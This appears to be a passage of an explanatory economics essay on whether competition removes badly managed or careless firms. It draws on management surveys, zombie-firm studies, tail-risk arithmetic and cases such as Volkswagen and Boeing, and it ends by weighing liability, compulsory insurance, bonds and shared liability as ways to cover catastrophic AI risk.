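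Even so, the plants that competition closed in Korea were weaker on average. Between 1990 and 1997, manufacturing plants about to close were typically 3 to 6 percent less productive than those that carried on. Plants that closed in 1997 were already 3.7 percent behind in 1990. Gaps this small are compatible with many individual errors, since many of the closing plants could still be more productive than many of the survivors.

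It is also debatable whether closing an overindebted firm is an error, since borrowing too much is a management mistake and the firm failed because of it. Stiglitz would reply that nobody could have foreseen the rise in interest rates, and that the closures harmed sound factories as well as the people who had arranged the loans.

### What the average requires

The claim that markets reward good management on average therefore depends on several conditions:

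- There are many trials, which can mean many firms or many years.
- The firms' errors are largely independent.
- Feedback reaches the firm, so that a mistake lowers the profit of whoever made it.
- Losses are small enough to leave survivors.
- There is enough time for better firms to grow before circumstances change.

More years of competition cannot correct a harm that doesn't reduce the profit of the firm causing it. If two paint makers differ only in that one keeps its waste out of the river, at no cost, they have the same average profit. The cleaner firm is then as likely to be behind in total profit as ahead, even after a thousand years. If treating the waste costs it $1 million a year, its chance of being ahead after a century is only 36 percent, and that chance falls with every further year.

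Some firms must survive to take over a failed firm's trade and learn from its mistake. If each of 1,000 firms has an independent 10 percent chance of closing this year, about 100 will close and 900 will remain. If instead a single event has a 10 percent chance of closing all of them, the average number of closures is still 100, but probably none will close. If the event happens, no firm will be left to do better. Some losses leave no chance to try again even when the firms survive, as with the fish in the river.

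The time competition needs depends on how quickly firms' quality becomes clear. New Korean plants were less productive in their first year than plants that were about to close, but those that survived had caught up with established plants by about their third year. Closing plants based on their first-year productivity would have eliminated many that would soon have become productive.

Too much speed can also do harm later. Stiglitz imagines a species that eats one food very efficiently and another that eats many foods less well. The specialist crowds out the generalist. When the specialist's food disappears, the generalist takes a long time to recover from small numbers. Similarly, paint makers that can work only with the cheapest binder may drive out those that can use several, and when the cheap binder runs out, hardly any flexible firms will be left to supply the paint.

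## How strongly do real markets reward good management?

So far, a well-managed firm has meant one that makes more profit than its rivals. Markets reward good management by that definition, so testing whether they do requires a measure of management that doesn't include profit. Economists now have two such measures, both based on asking managers how they run their plants.

### Scoring a factory

In the World Management Survey, which began in 2002, an interviewer talks to a plant manager by telephone for at least 45 minutes about 18 practices, such as how the plant tracks production, whether its targets are sensible and how it promotes people. The interviewer scores each practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). As Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021) explain in *World Management Survey at 18*, the questions are open-ended, so managers can't easily guess which answer would score well, and interviewers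 usually know nothing about the company beforehand. The survey has covered more than 13,000 firms in some 35 countries. Its main drawback is the cost, $300 to $500 per interview.

The U.S. Census Bureau uses a cheaper form with 16 multiple-choice questions on management, which about 32,000 factories answered in each of 2010, 2015 and 2021. One question is about the basis for promoting managers, with answers ranging from performance and ability alone to mainly other things, such as family connections. Each factory gets a score between 0 and 1. Because managers fill in the form themselves, they can overstate how well their plant is run more easily than in an interview.

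The surveys leave out some of what managers do, such as pricing, finance and innovation. A paint plant could also get full marks while its waste was killing fish.

Even so, firms with higher scores tend to be larger and more productive, and they grow faster and survive longer. This link is similar across countries. *Adding a piece to the productivity puzzle* (Saporta-Eksten, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2017) found that among American factories, management mattered as much for productivity as factors such as adopting new technology. These are correlations, and some of the causation could run the other way, since a firm that is already doing well can afford more careful record-keeping.

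American firms have the highest average score, partly because the United States has unusually few very badly managed firms. Competition might have removed the rest, but the same pattern would appear if American managers had better training.

### What well-managed firms do with their plants

Sadun, Schuh and colleagues looked for the process directly in *Management and Firm Dynamism* (2025). They matched the census scores to records of which company owned each American factory, then followed the companies for about five years as they opened, closed, bought and sold plants.

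Better-managed firms did more of all four. The table compares two firms whose scores differ by 0.2, roughly the effect of changing three of the 16 answers from the worst option to the best.

| What the better-managed firm did | Extra plants per 100 owned at the start |
|---|---|
| Opened | 1.4 |
| Closed | 1.1 |
| Bought | 2.1 |
| Sold | 0.7 |

Overall, the better-managed firm gained about 1.7 more plants per 100 than the other. Most of the gain came from buying existing plants, because its extra openings and closures nearly cancelled out.

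Well-managed firms close more plants in these figures because the figures cover only firms that survived. When Sadun and colleagues also counted firms that shut down completely, plants belonging to well-managed firms were less likely to close, as we would expect if competition closes badly managed plants. Sadun and colleagues suggest that well-managed firms are more willing to try out new plants and quicker to give up on those that do badly, so closing a plant can be a sign of good management in a surviving firm.

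Good management also spreads within a company. If one firm scores 0.2 higher than another, the new plants it opens score about 0.08 higher. When a plant changes hands, its score moves over five years toward its new owner's, by a fifth to a third of the gap between the two owners' scores. Its revenue per worker grows about 7 percent more if the buyer scores 0.2 higher than the seller. In the international data, the revenue of a firm that joined a better-managed group rose about 14 percent more for each standard deviation in the group's score, even though such groups cut investment in the firms they bought.

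Buyers chose these plants, and good managers may be good at spotting plants that are about to improve. In the international data, pre-takeover trends did not differ significantly between firms bought by better-managed groups and those bought by worse-managed groups, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### What happens in the model

The findings in the previous section are all observed, but Sadun and colleagues had to build a model to estimate what would happen if competition were weaker or mergers were illegal. In the model, management consists of the ability of the people at the top, which benefits every plant the firm owns, and each plant's own practices, which cost money to improve and decay by about 6 percent a year without further investment.

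Nine of the model's parameters come from earlier research or standard assumptions, and ten others were estimated by adjusting them until the simulated firms behaved roughly like the real ones. The match is uneven. Good management encourages firms to open new plants less in the model than in the data, and encourages them to buy plants more. A takeover also improves a simulated plant immediately, whereas the real gains in revenue took about four years to appear.

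In the first simulation, nobody can buy or sell a plant, so good managers can't take over badly run ones and output falls. Sadun and colleagues say that this ban would reduce both GDP and the average quality of management by about 15 percent. But average output per plant falls from 4.15 with mergers to 3.62 without them, which is a drop of 13 percent. The 15 percent figure is the gain in output from allowing mergers, from 3.62 to 4.15.

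This result is a weak argument against blocking any particular merger, because the simulation includes the main benefit of mergers but not the main reason governments block them. In the model, customers respond to a plant's price the same way whoever owns the plant, so a firm never gains the power to raise prices by buying its rivals.

The second simulation weakens competition by making customers less sensitive to price. In the standard version of the model, a plant that raises its price by 1 percent loses about 5 percent of its sales. When customers care less about price, a badly managed plant with high costs can charge more and keep most of its sales, and a well-managed plant gains less by undercutting it. Simulated output falls by 10 percent, both because competition selects less strongly for well-managed plants and because plants invest less in improving their management.

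Sadun and colleagues also compared countries, this time using real scores from the international survey. Suppose a country has two firms, one scoring 4 and the other 2. If both employ the same number of people, the average worker's firm scores 3. If the better firm employs 80 percent of the workers, the average rises to 3.6, although neither firm's score has changed. The extra 0.6 measures how far workers are concentrated in the better-managed firm.

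On average, about a quarter of the management gap between the United States and other countries exists because American workers are more concentrated in well-managed firms. The rest exists because firms elsewhere have lower management scores, regardless of size. Where people work explains most of the gap for rich countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada, while lower scores explain most of it for poorer countries such as Ghana and Mozambique.

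Stronger competition is one possible reason American workers are more concentrated in well-managed firms, though the scores can't confirm it. Scur, Ohlmacher and Van Reenen (2024) provide some support, finding that larger firms tend to have more structured management, especially in countries with more open markets.

Sadun and colleagues use the scores to estimate that management accounts for about a fifth of the productivity gap between the United States and other countries. If a quarter of that fifth reflects the movement of workers toward better-managed firms, that movement explains about 5 percent of the whole gap. This matters for living standards, but most of the difference between rich and poor countries has other causes.

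The conversion depends on an estimate of how much better management raises output. Sadun and colleagues took theirs from an experiment in India.

### Why had competition not fixed the cotton mills?

*Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants. Random choice rules out reverse causation, because a plant's success did not affect how much help it received.

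The study involved 28 plants belonging to 17 firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). The firms were large, with about 270 employees on average, and each was owned and managed by a family. Of the plants that would later get the full treatment, 93 percent recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29 percent checked the records every day, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

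Consultants spent a month in every plant and recommended changes from a list of 38 standard practices. In the treatment plants, they stayed another four months to help make the changes. The share of the 38 practices in use rose by 38 percentage points in the treatment plants and by 12 points in the plants that had only the first month. Management did not change on average in more than a hundred nearby plants that took no part.

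The treatment plants' productivity rose by about 17 percent in the first year. They scrapped less cloth, their looms broke down less often, and they kept less yarn in stock. The researchers estimated that each plant's annual profit roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000.

If simple changes could double a firm's profit, some firm should have made them already and taken business from the rest. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues think the main obstacle was a lack of information. Many owners had never heard of these practices or did not believe they would be profitable. Even during the experiment, some agreed to the larger changes only after seeing a small one work.

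That explains why a typical firm did not improve, but not why better firms had failed to drive out worse ones. The researchers attribute the worse firms' survival to limits on managers' time. A well-run firm takes business from its rivals by growing, and to grow it needs people to run new plants. In these firms, every director belonged to the owning family. If owners trust only relatives with senior jobs, the size of the family limits the size of the firm, however profitable it is. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) also cited obstacles to new firms entering the industry.

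The researchers returned in 2017 and found all 17 firms still there, though one was closing. That firm had received the full consulting help, but its owner had died without a close male relative to take over, and his widow was selling the site for housing. So over about nine years, bad management had not closed any of the firms in the study, including those that had received only a month of advice. Seventeen firms are far too few to measure a closure rate, but the one closure shows that a firm can exit for reasons unrelated to its management, without correcting any mistake.

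The treatment plants had kept most of their gains. The share of practices they used had risen from 25 percent to 60 percent during the experiment, then fallen to 46 percent. The other plants' share had fallen too, so the gap between the two groups was still about 20 percentage points. Treatment plants most often dropped a practice because a new plant manager had arrived. Bloom and colleagues estimate that output per worker was still about 35 percent higher in the treated firms, though they inferred this from the number of looms per employee.

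The new practices spread much more within firms than between them. Owners copied them to their other plants, which by 2017 were as well managed as the plants where the consultants had worked. The firms that had received only the month of advice also picked up a few practices from elsewhere in the industry. But the researchers found none that reported learning from a treated firm, even though the treated firms were in the same trade near the same city.

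### A profitable plant can be an inefficient one

Suppose one concrete plant makes 10 percent less concrete than another from the same materials and labour, but charges 15 percent more because its nearest rival is an hour's drive away. Its revenue is 3.5 percent higher. In most research on productivity, it would rank as the better plant, because economists usually know what a plant earned but not what prices it charged.

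*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2005) avoided this problem by studying 11 products that vary little in quality and for which the American manufacturing census recorded physical quantities. The products included concrete, white bread, plywood and block ice. The paper measured how much each plant produced from its inputs and estimated the strength of demand for the plant's product, meaning roughly how much more it sold than other plants would at the same price.

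About 20 percent of the plants closed between one census and the next, five years later. A plant with demand one standard deviation above average was 5 percentage points less likely to close, while the same advantage in physical productivity reduced the chance of closing by only 1.2 points, about a quarter as much. Concrete plants were the most numerous in the sample, but weighting plants by revenue changed the results little.

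The theory of selection predicts this, since a firm needs profits to survive and efficiency is only one source of them. Strong demand can come from good management, for example if a concrete plant always delivers on time, or from a lucky location or a lack of nearby rivals. Foster and colleagues could not tell these causes apart because their measure of demand includes all the differences in plants' sales that price does not explain.

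Their results also suggest some caution in interpreting the takeovers that Sadun and colleagues studied. A plant's revenue per worker can rise after a takeover because the new owner runs it better or charges more. The improvement in management scores supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

For new plants, revenue is misleading in the opposite direction. They are more efficient than established plants on average but charge lower prices, so revenue understates their efficiency. Measured by physical output, productivity grew 5.1 percent over five years, and replacing old plants with new ones contributed about 1.35 percentage points of that growth. Measured by revenue, replacement contributed only 0.9 points. On either measure, most of the growth came from plants that stayed open and improved, which fits Backus's finding for the concrete industry.

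### Firms that cannot pay their interest

Economists call a firm a zombie if it keeps operating even though its profits don't cover its interest. For example, it might make $1 million before interest and owe its bank $1.5 million in interest. Creditors sometimes let such a firm continue when they could be expected to close it or force it to change. A bank may prefer to lend it a little more because closing it would mean admitting that the loan has gone bad. The term became well known after Japan's economy stagnated in the 1990s.

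*Zombie Firms and Productivity* (Andler, 2026) counts zombie firms in France using tax records from 2009 to 2023. They make up 3.7 percent of established French-owned firms and employ about 8 percent of those firms' workers. Some large multinationals report their profits abroad to save tax, which can make a healthy company look like a zombie in France. Correcting for this lowered the estimated share of French multinationals' employees who work for zombies from 14 percent to 10 percent on average.

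Government support can quickly suspend market discipline, as it did during the pandemic. Zombie firms are normally more likely than other firms to go bankrupt. In 2020, when governments across Europe were supporting businesses, that difference collapsed in France, and it had not fully returned by 2023. Zombies' share of employment rose only from about 8 percent to a peak of 9 percent in 2022, and was back at 8 percent a year later.

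It is less clear how much harm zombies do to other firms. Andler found that industries with more zombies had fewer bankruptcies of any kind. They also had fewer new firms, but the evidence became inconclusive once he allowed for lasting differences between industries and changes over time. Workers seemed to move less readily toward productive firms in these industries, yet healthy firms grew about as fast as elsewhere. Some industries may have few closures for other reasons, and zombies would then accumulate there without causing the problem.

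Selection still affects zombies. *Fear the walking dead*, an OECD study of one member country, found that the most productive zombies tended to restructure while the least productive closed. But zombies closed only at much lower productivity than other firms did. And some zombies, like some of the firms that failed in Korea, are probably sound apart from their debts.

Investment has also become less responsive to productivity. *Declining and diverging investment responsiveness to firm productivity*, by Broberg, Marcolin and Sartori, covers firms in 17 OECD countries from 2003 to 2022. If capital goes where it is most useful, more productive firms should invest more in buildings and machinery than less productive ones. This link between productivity and investment became much weaker after the 2008 financial crisis and has only partly recovered. It was weaker in concentrated markets and in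 countries with inefficient insolvency procedures. The most productive firms were less affected than the rest.

At least one measure has improved. Alais and Scott (2025), in *Ralentissement de la productivité et démographie des entreprises*, found that movements of workers between firms in France lowered productivity, when selection should raise it, but that this loss tended to shrink over the period they studied.

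Reforming insolvency law can help. Nilsson Hakkala and Kumar (2026), in *Zombies, Insolvency Reform, and Misallocation of Capital*, examined such reforms in 22 economies between 2003 and 2024. After effective reforms, creditors recovered more of their money and cases took less time. Zombies and other distressed firms borrowed less and paid more for their loans, while firms that had struggled to get credit could borrow more to invest. The researchers estimate that the reforms raised productivity by 3.5 percent over five years. Governments often reform several things at once, so some of that gain may have other causes, but the changes in lending are what one would expect if the insolvency reforms were working.

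### How fast the better firms take over

The American census figures give a rough estimate of how quickly better-managed firms increase their share of an industry. A firm that scores 0.2 higher on management gains about 1.7 more plants per 100 over five years, so its number of plants grows about a third of a percentage point faster each year. If that lead stayed constant and nothing else changed, well-managed firms with 10 percent of an industry's plants would need about 650 years to reach half.

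The true figure is probably much lower. The calculation leaves out growth inside each plant and the closure of whole firms, both of which favour good management. It also leaves out badly managed plants that improve after a takeover. But even a process ten times as fast would take 65 years, longer than most managers' careers.

The rules firms compete under can change much sooner than that. In the American industries that Foster and colleagues studied, replacing old plants with new ones added about 0.27 percentage points a year to productivity. The estimated gain from insolvency reform was about 0.7 points a year for five years. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different countries and measure different things, but it suggests that how quickly competition replaces bad management depends a great deal on how courts and banks treat firms that can't pay their debts.

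## When does competition reward the careless firm, and can liability or insurance stop it?

Courts and banks can speed up the closure of unprofitable firms, but this reduces harm only if the unprofitable firms are also the harmful ones. A paint maker that pipes its waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, and can use the money to cut its price or open another plant. It then grows faster than a cleaner rival that is equally well run. Stiglitz compares this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. He argues that unless somebody charges for the damage, firms that treat the environment properly will not survive against firms that don't.

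That may be too strong when the saving is small. If skipping waste treatment raises a firm's growth from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent, dirty firms that start with a tenth of the market would take about 450 years to reach half of it. But the practice can spread faster than that, because managers copy their rivals and a plant can stop treating its waste in a day.

### Harm that comes too late to matter

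Competition can fail to weed out even firms that harm their own customers, if the harm takes long enough to appear. Stiglitz gives the example of cigarette companies, among which those best at developing and selling addictive products prospered regardless of the effects on people's health.

The maker of the flaking paint lost a fifth of its customers within about a year. If the paint had made people ill thirty years later, the firm would have kept those customers for decades, and there might have been no firm left to sue. Only about one in eight listed companies in North America lasts thirty years, though some of the others merge, and the buyer may inherit the claims. A victim must also show which firm caused the harm. The Scioto madtom probably died out from several kinds of pollution at once, so a court would have struggled to divide the blame.

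Investors face a similar delay. Stiglitz describes a financial product that beats a safe investment almost every year but occasionally loses much of its value. Suppose the safe investment pays 4 percent a year. The product pays 6 percent, except that each year it has a 5 percent chance of losing half its value. Its average return is only 3.2 percent, yet it has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a loss. Most investors who judge it by a decade of results will prefer it to the safe investment.

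### A one percent chance of ruin

Market selection can favour firms that take a tail risk, which is a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose careful firms in an industry grow 2 percent a year. Careless firms skip a precaution, which lets them grow 5 percent, but each runs a 1 percent chance every year of an accident that destroys it. After these losses, the careless firms as a group still grow 3.95 percent a year (1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395), so they gain nearly 2 percent a year on the careful firms.

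The table starts the careless firms with 10 percent of the market and assumes that their accidents are independent.

| Years | Original careless firms still operating | Careless firms' share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 12% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 42% |
| 116 | 31% | 50% |
| 200 | 13% | 83% |

By the time careless firms hold half the market, accidents have destroyed more than two-thirds of the original careless firms, but the survivors have grown enough to make up for their losses. Competition would favor careful firms only if the yearly chance of an accident rose above about 2.9 percent.

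A manager of one of these firms has a 74 percent chance of completing a thirty-year career without an accident, and may sincerely believe that the precaution was a waste of money. Managers of careful firms may come to agree. If they copy their fastest-growing rivals, the precaution could disappear from the industry much sooner than the table suggests.

This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, so the growth rates are the same whether the accident only burns down the firm's own factory or also poisons a city.

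It also matters whether the careless firms fail independently. If they all have the same flaw, one accident could destroy them together. Until it happens, they grow the full 3 percentage points faster, and they reach half the market after 76 years if there is no accident before then. The chance of that is 47 percent. If they do get that far, the accident will destroy at least half the industry.

A bad firm can also outlast a good one even when its own failure is certain. Stiglitz imagines a firm with plenty of money and an inferior product that its owner sincerely thinks is superior. For example, the firm might have $50 million and lose $10 million a year by selling below cost, while a better rival with $15 million loses $5 million a year trying to match its prices. The better firm runs out of money after three years and the worse one after five, leaving customers with neither. Stiglitz points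 out that lenders would keep the better firm going if they knew which one it was, but they often don't know.

### Borrowed money and expected rescues

Stiglitz thinks something like this happened in American banking before the 2008 crisis. Some bankers at the failed investment banks later claimed they had known that their heavy borrowing was dangerous. They argued that they had no choice, because a more cautious bank would have earned less for its shareholders, who would have replaced its managers or sold it to a rival.

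The bankers' claim is partly right. Suppose a bank earns 5 percent on its assets and pays 4 percent on its debts. With $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion borrowed, it makes $140 million a year, a return of 14 percent for its owners. If it borrows $29 billion instead, the return rises to 34 percent. But a 4 percent fall in the value of its assets would then make it insolvent, while with $9 billion borrowed it could survive a fall more than twice as large. The claim is also a convenient excuse, since many of the bankers had grown rich from the borrowing and kept the money.

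An expected rescue makes the problem worse. If the government saves every careless firm in the earlier example, and each keeps its old size after an accident, the careless firms reach half the market in 76 years instead of 116. Selection also no longer turns against them at any accident rate. Firms then have a reason to become too big for a government to let fail, and Stiglitz argues that the banks that survived the crisis were often those that understood this best. He also notes that Goldman Sachs collected $13 billion on a contract with the insurer AIG when the government rescued AIG. Goldman might or might not have survived without that money, so its survival is poor evidence that it was well run.

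### Volkswagen and Boeing

Careless firms outside banking can stay large too. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an essay about AI companies, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people, after managers had played down flaws they knew about in its flight control system. Both were giants in highly competitive industries and still are. The essay argues that pressure to bring a good product to market sooner and more cheaply than rivals drove both companies' behaviour, and that a habit of cutting corners may help a company even if it sometimes gets caught.

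Both companies paid billions of dollars in settlements and penalties, and had other costs as well. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims by American regulators and car owners, and in 2017 it agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. About $1.77 billion of that was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the people killed, and $244 million was a fine.

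Such sums deter firms less when managers think they are unlikely to be caught. If Volkswagen's managers had foreseen the $19 billion but thought there was only a one in ten chance of discovery, their expected cost would have been $1.9 billion. The harm from the cars' exhaust fell mostly on people who had never bought a Volkswagen. Boeing's victims were passengers, and its customers, the airlines, had strong reasons to care about safety, though they have few other makers of large aircraft to choose from.

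The survival of these two companies shows that serious carelessness doesn't always remove a firm from the market. It doesn't show how often cutting corners is profitable, because the essay doesn't count the firms that cut corners and closed. Both companies were also enormous before they were caught, and a smaller firm might not have survived the same penalties.

### When the harm is bigger than the firm

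The obvious remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they do, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. The legal economist Steven Shavell has analysed how having too few assets weakens a firm's incentive to take care.

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1 percent chance this year of causing an accident that does $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but the firm can lose at most its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. Removing the risk would cost $50 million. Society would gain if the firm did this, but the firm would be spending $50 million to save $10 million, so it doesn't. The other $190 million of expected harm falls on the victims.

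The firm would have to be worth at least $5 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. A worse accident wouldn't change its decision, because it would lose the same $1 billion even if the harm were $200 billion.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage. But he notes that a firm with few assets in effect gets a discount on precautions that make an accident less likely, because victims can no longer claim the money spent on them. If there is still a 50 percent chance of an accident after the firm has spent its $50 million, then on average half of that money would have gone to victims anyway. With a 1 percent chance, the discount is at most 1 percent, or $500,000, far too little to change the result. The judgment-proof problem is therefore most serious for rare disasters.

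### Stricter liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a firm pays for an accident if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable. Copying its rivals may not be a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. This kind of rule is useful when competition has led a whole industry to skip a precaution.

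Strict liability makes the firm pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Victims don't need to prove carelessness, which is often hard when only the firm knows what it did. But they still have to prove that the firm caused the harm, and they can't collect more than the firm has. Under either rule, the firm in the example loses at most $1 billion, so it doesn't buy the precaution.

Strict liability doesn't deter the careless firms in the table either. The accident already destroys them, so a court can't take anything more from them. Deterring them would require a cost they pay every year.

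### Making the firm insure itself

An insurance premium is such a cost. If the law requires the firm to insure against the full $20 billion, an insurer that expects to pay out $200 million a year has to charge at least that much. If the firm takes the $50 million precaution, the risk and most of the premium disappear, leaving the firm about $150 million better off. The insurance has to be compulsory, because no firm would willingly pay $200 million to protect itself against an expected loss of $10 million.

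The careless firms' lead as a group in the table would also disappear under a fairly modest requirement that cost them about 2 percent of their assets in extra insurance premiums each year. With a 1 percent yearly risk, a premium of that size buys cover worth about twice the firm's assets.

All this assumes that the insurer can see which firms are careful. If it can't, it has to charge every firm the same premium. Insured firms then have even less reason to take care because the insurer will pay for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting premises, refusing risky customers and rejecting claims from those who broke the rules. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that buying insurance reduces harm overall. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not pay for his research.

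Some insurers have clearly made their customers safer. Fire insurers founded the American body that writes fire codes in 1896, and car insurers founded a crash-testing institute in 1959. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains why an insurer may do more for safety than its customers would. The owner of a fire-resistant house gets no reward for also protecting the houses next door, but a company that insures the whole street benefits from that protection.

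Other insurers have failed to do this, and Trout lists cases in which they undercharged to win customers or helped policyholders hide information. Selection can favour careless insurers as well as careless manufacturers. If one insurer charges $100 million for the risk in the example and another charges $200 million, the cheaper one gets the business and looks very profitable in 99 years out of 100. Stiglitz makes a similar point about AIG. An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, so nobody can tell whether it is making money without knowing how likely the claims are.

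Insurance also covers only harm that a firm can be held liable for. If nobody can sue the paint maker over the fish, its insurer has no claims to pay, so it doesn't charge extra for the waste. Firms can't insure against harm they cause on purpose, either.

### What insurers will cover for AI

AI is a test of these ideas because its developers could cause losses far larger than insurers are used to. Until recently, most business insurance covered AI unintentionally, because the policies didn't mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers want to stop because a mistake that would once have produced one claim can now produce thousands at once. For example, one badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line can pass thousands of defective products before a person notices. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base their prices.

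In January 2026 the organization that drafts standard American insurance policies released three optional clauses that exclude generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and some other harms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an even broader clause from the insurer W. R. Berkley, which can exclude claims because a company failed to notice that someone else's material was made by AI.

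Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. That count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer may file a clause and not use it. AIG, for example, has permission to apply its exclusion but no current plans to do so, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Joe Lam, who helped write the standard clauses, told Insurance Journal that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a customer at all.

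Some specialist insurers do cover AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re mostly advertises cover for AI systems whose performance declines, while others offer cover for false statements by AI or for deepfakes. The comparison relies on insurers' public claims, so it doesn't show what they would pay. The policies are also small, with upper limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

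*OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter thought the true figure was much lower. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Risk warnings in such filings tend to be thorough, but insurance brokers give a similar account. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said the main fear is that one AI provider's mistake could turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insurance works by pooling mostly independent risks, and customers who use the same model don't have independent risks.

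OpenAI's standard business contract also caps its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other developers offer comparable terms, with exceptions for some copyright and patent claims. Much of the remaining risk therefore stays with customers, whose insurers may now exclude it.

Developers can also set aside money in their own insurance company, called a captive. This makes a fund available for claims but doesn't add to the developer's total assets, so a developer with too little to pay a judgment still can't pay it. Trout would bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement this way. He proposes a requirement limited to catastrophes, written so that a few major developers end up sharing one specialized insurer, preferably one they own together. A single insurer wouldn't have to cut its prices to win customers, and it would benefit from safety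 research that helped any of them. But it would have only a few customers with similar risks, so it would need a lot of capital or outside help to survive even one disaster.

### Money put up beforehand

A firm could instead deposit money, known as a bond, with the government before starting a dangerous activity and lose it if there is an accident. The firm's owners can't pay themselves the money first, and victims can collect it even if the firm goes bankrupt.

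The bond would have to be larger than the firm could afford on its own. In the example, the firm is worth only $1 billion but won't buy the precaution unless it stands to lose $5 billion. A backer would have to put up the other $4 billion and, like an insurer, work out how careful the firm is. If the backer charged 2 percent a year on that amount, the firm would pay $80 million, more than the precaution costs. Unless the charge fell when the firm took more care, a large bond would keep small firms out of the industry, even careful ones.

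Economists have compared insurance with a rule that requires firms to hold minimum assets. Trout reports that in theory neither is always better. Asset requirements may work better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds to investors, who would earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also lists these bonds as a possible way to pay for AI catastrophes. They could bring in capital that insurers lack. But they would make developers more careful only if more careful developers paid less interest, and investors would find it as hard as insurers do to judge how careful a developer is.

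### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI company can't pay in full for a catastrophe it has caused, the other leading AI companies should pay the rest. American states already use a similar system for insurance, in which surviving insurers cover some of a failed insurer's claims.

Suppose there are ten firms like the one in the example, each worth $1 billion and each with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm. Under the new rule, victims could collect up to $10 billion instead of $1 billion. The precaution is still worth no more than $10 million to the firm that takes it, since an accident would ruin that firm with or without the rule. But the accident would now ruin the other nine firms too, so one firm's precaution is worth about $9 million to each of the ten, or about $90 million in all, well over its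 $50 million cost. The firms would have good reason to agree that everyone must take the precaution, and to check that everyone does.

Friedman hopes for this kind of peer monitoring, and it is the main attraction of his plan. Rivals may understand the technology better than an insurer or a government inspector. He suggests exempting their safety agreements from competition law where necessary.

Ten firms still can't pay for $20 billion of harm. Friedman's own comparison is with the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The rule could also bankrupt careful firms as well as the careless one, leaving nobody to take over the trade.

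The way the bill is divided also affects whether firms have a reason to take precautions. Friedman would charge riskier firms more, and suggests measuring risk by factors such as computing power, the size of a firm's models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure how big a firm is. A firm that bought the $50 million precaution would owe as much as before, unless the formula also counted precautions.

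Friedman would normally make the guilty firm use up its own money before its rivals paid anything. He allows exceptions, for example if the firm is close to a major advance in safety. Competitors would then be bailing out the firm instead of taxpayers, and a firm that expected a bailout would have less to fear from an accident. He suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan.

### The nuclear precedent

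Nuclear power is the closest precedent for much of this. In the 1950s, American insurers said they would not fully insure reactors at any price electricity companies could afford. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a federal system for paying for accidents and is now due to run until 2065. Reactor operators must carry insurance, and they must also contribute if another operator's accident costs more than that operator's insurance covers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model.

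The act also caps the industry's liability. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. For any harm above the cap, the operators are in the same position as the judgment-proof firm. If a government promises to pay the rest, it protects the victims but also promises the operators a bailout.

In nuclear power, other rules partly make up for the missing incentive. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, and a single federal agency monitors them. CSIS doubts that the comparison applies easily to AI, where thousands of companies use the same few models for different purposes and an insurer often can't find out whether a customer is using AI.

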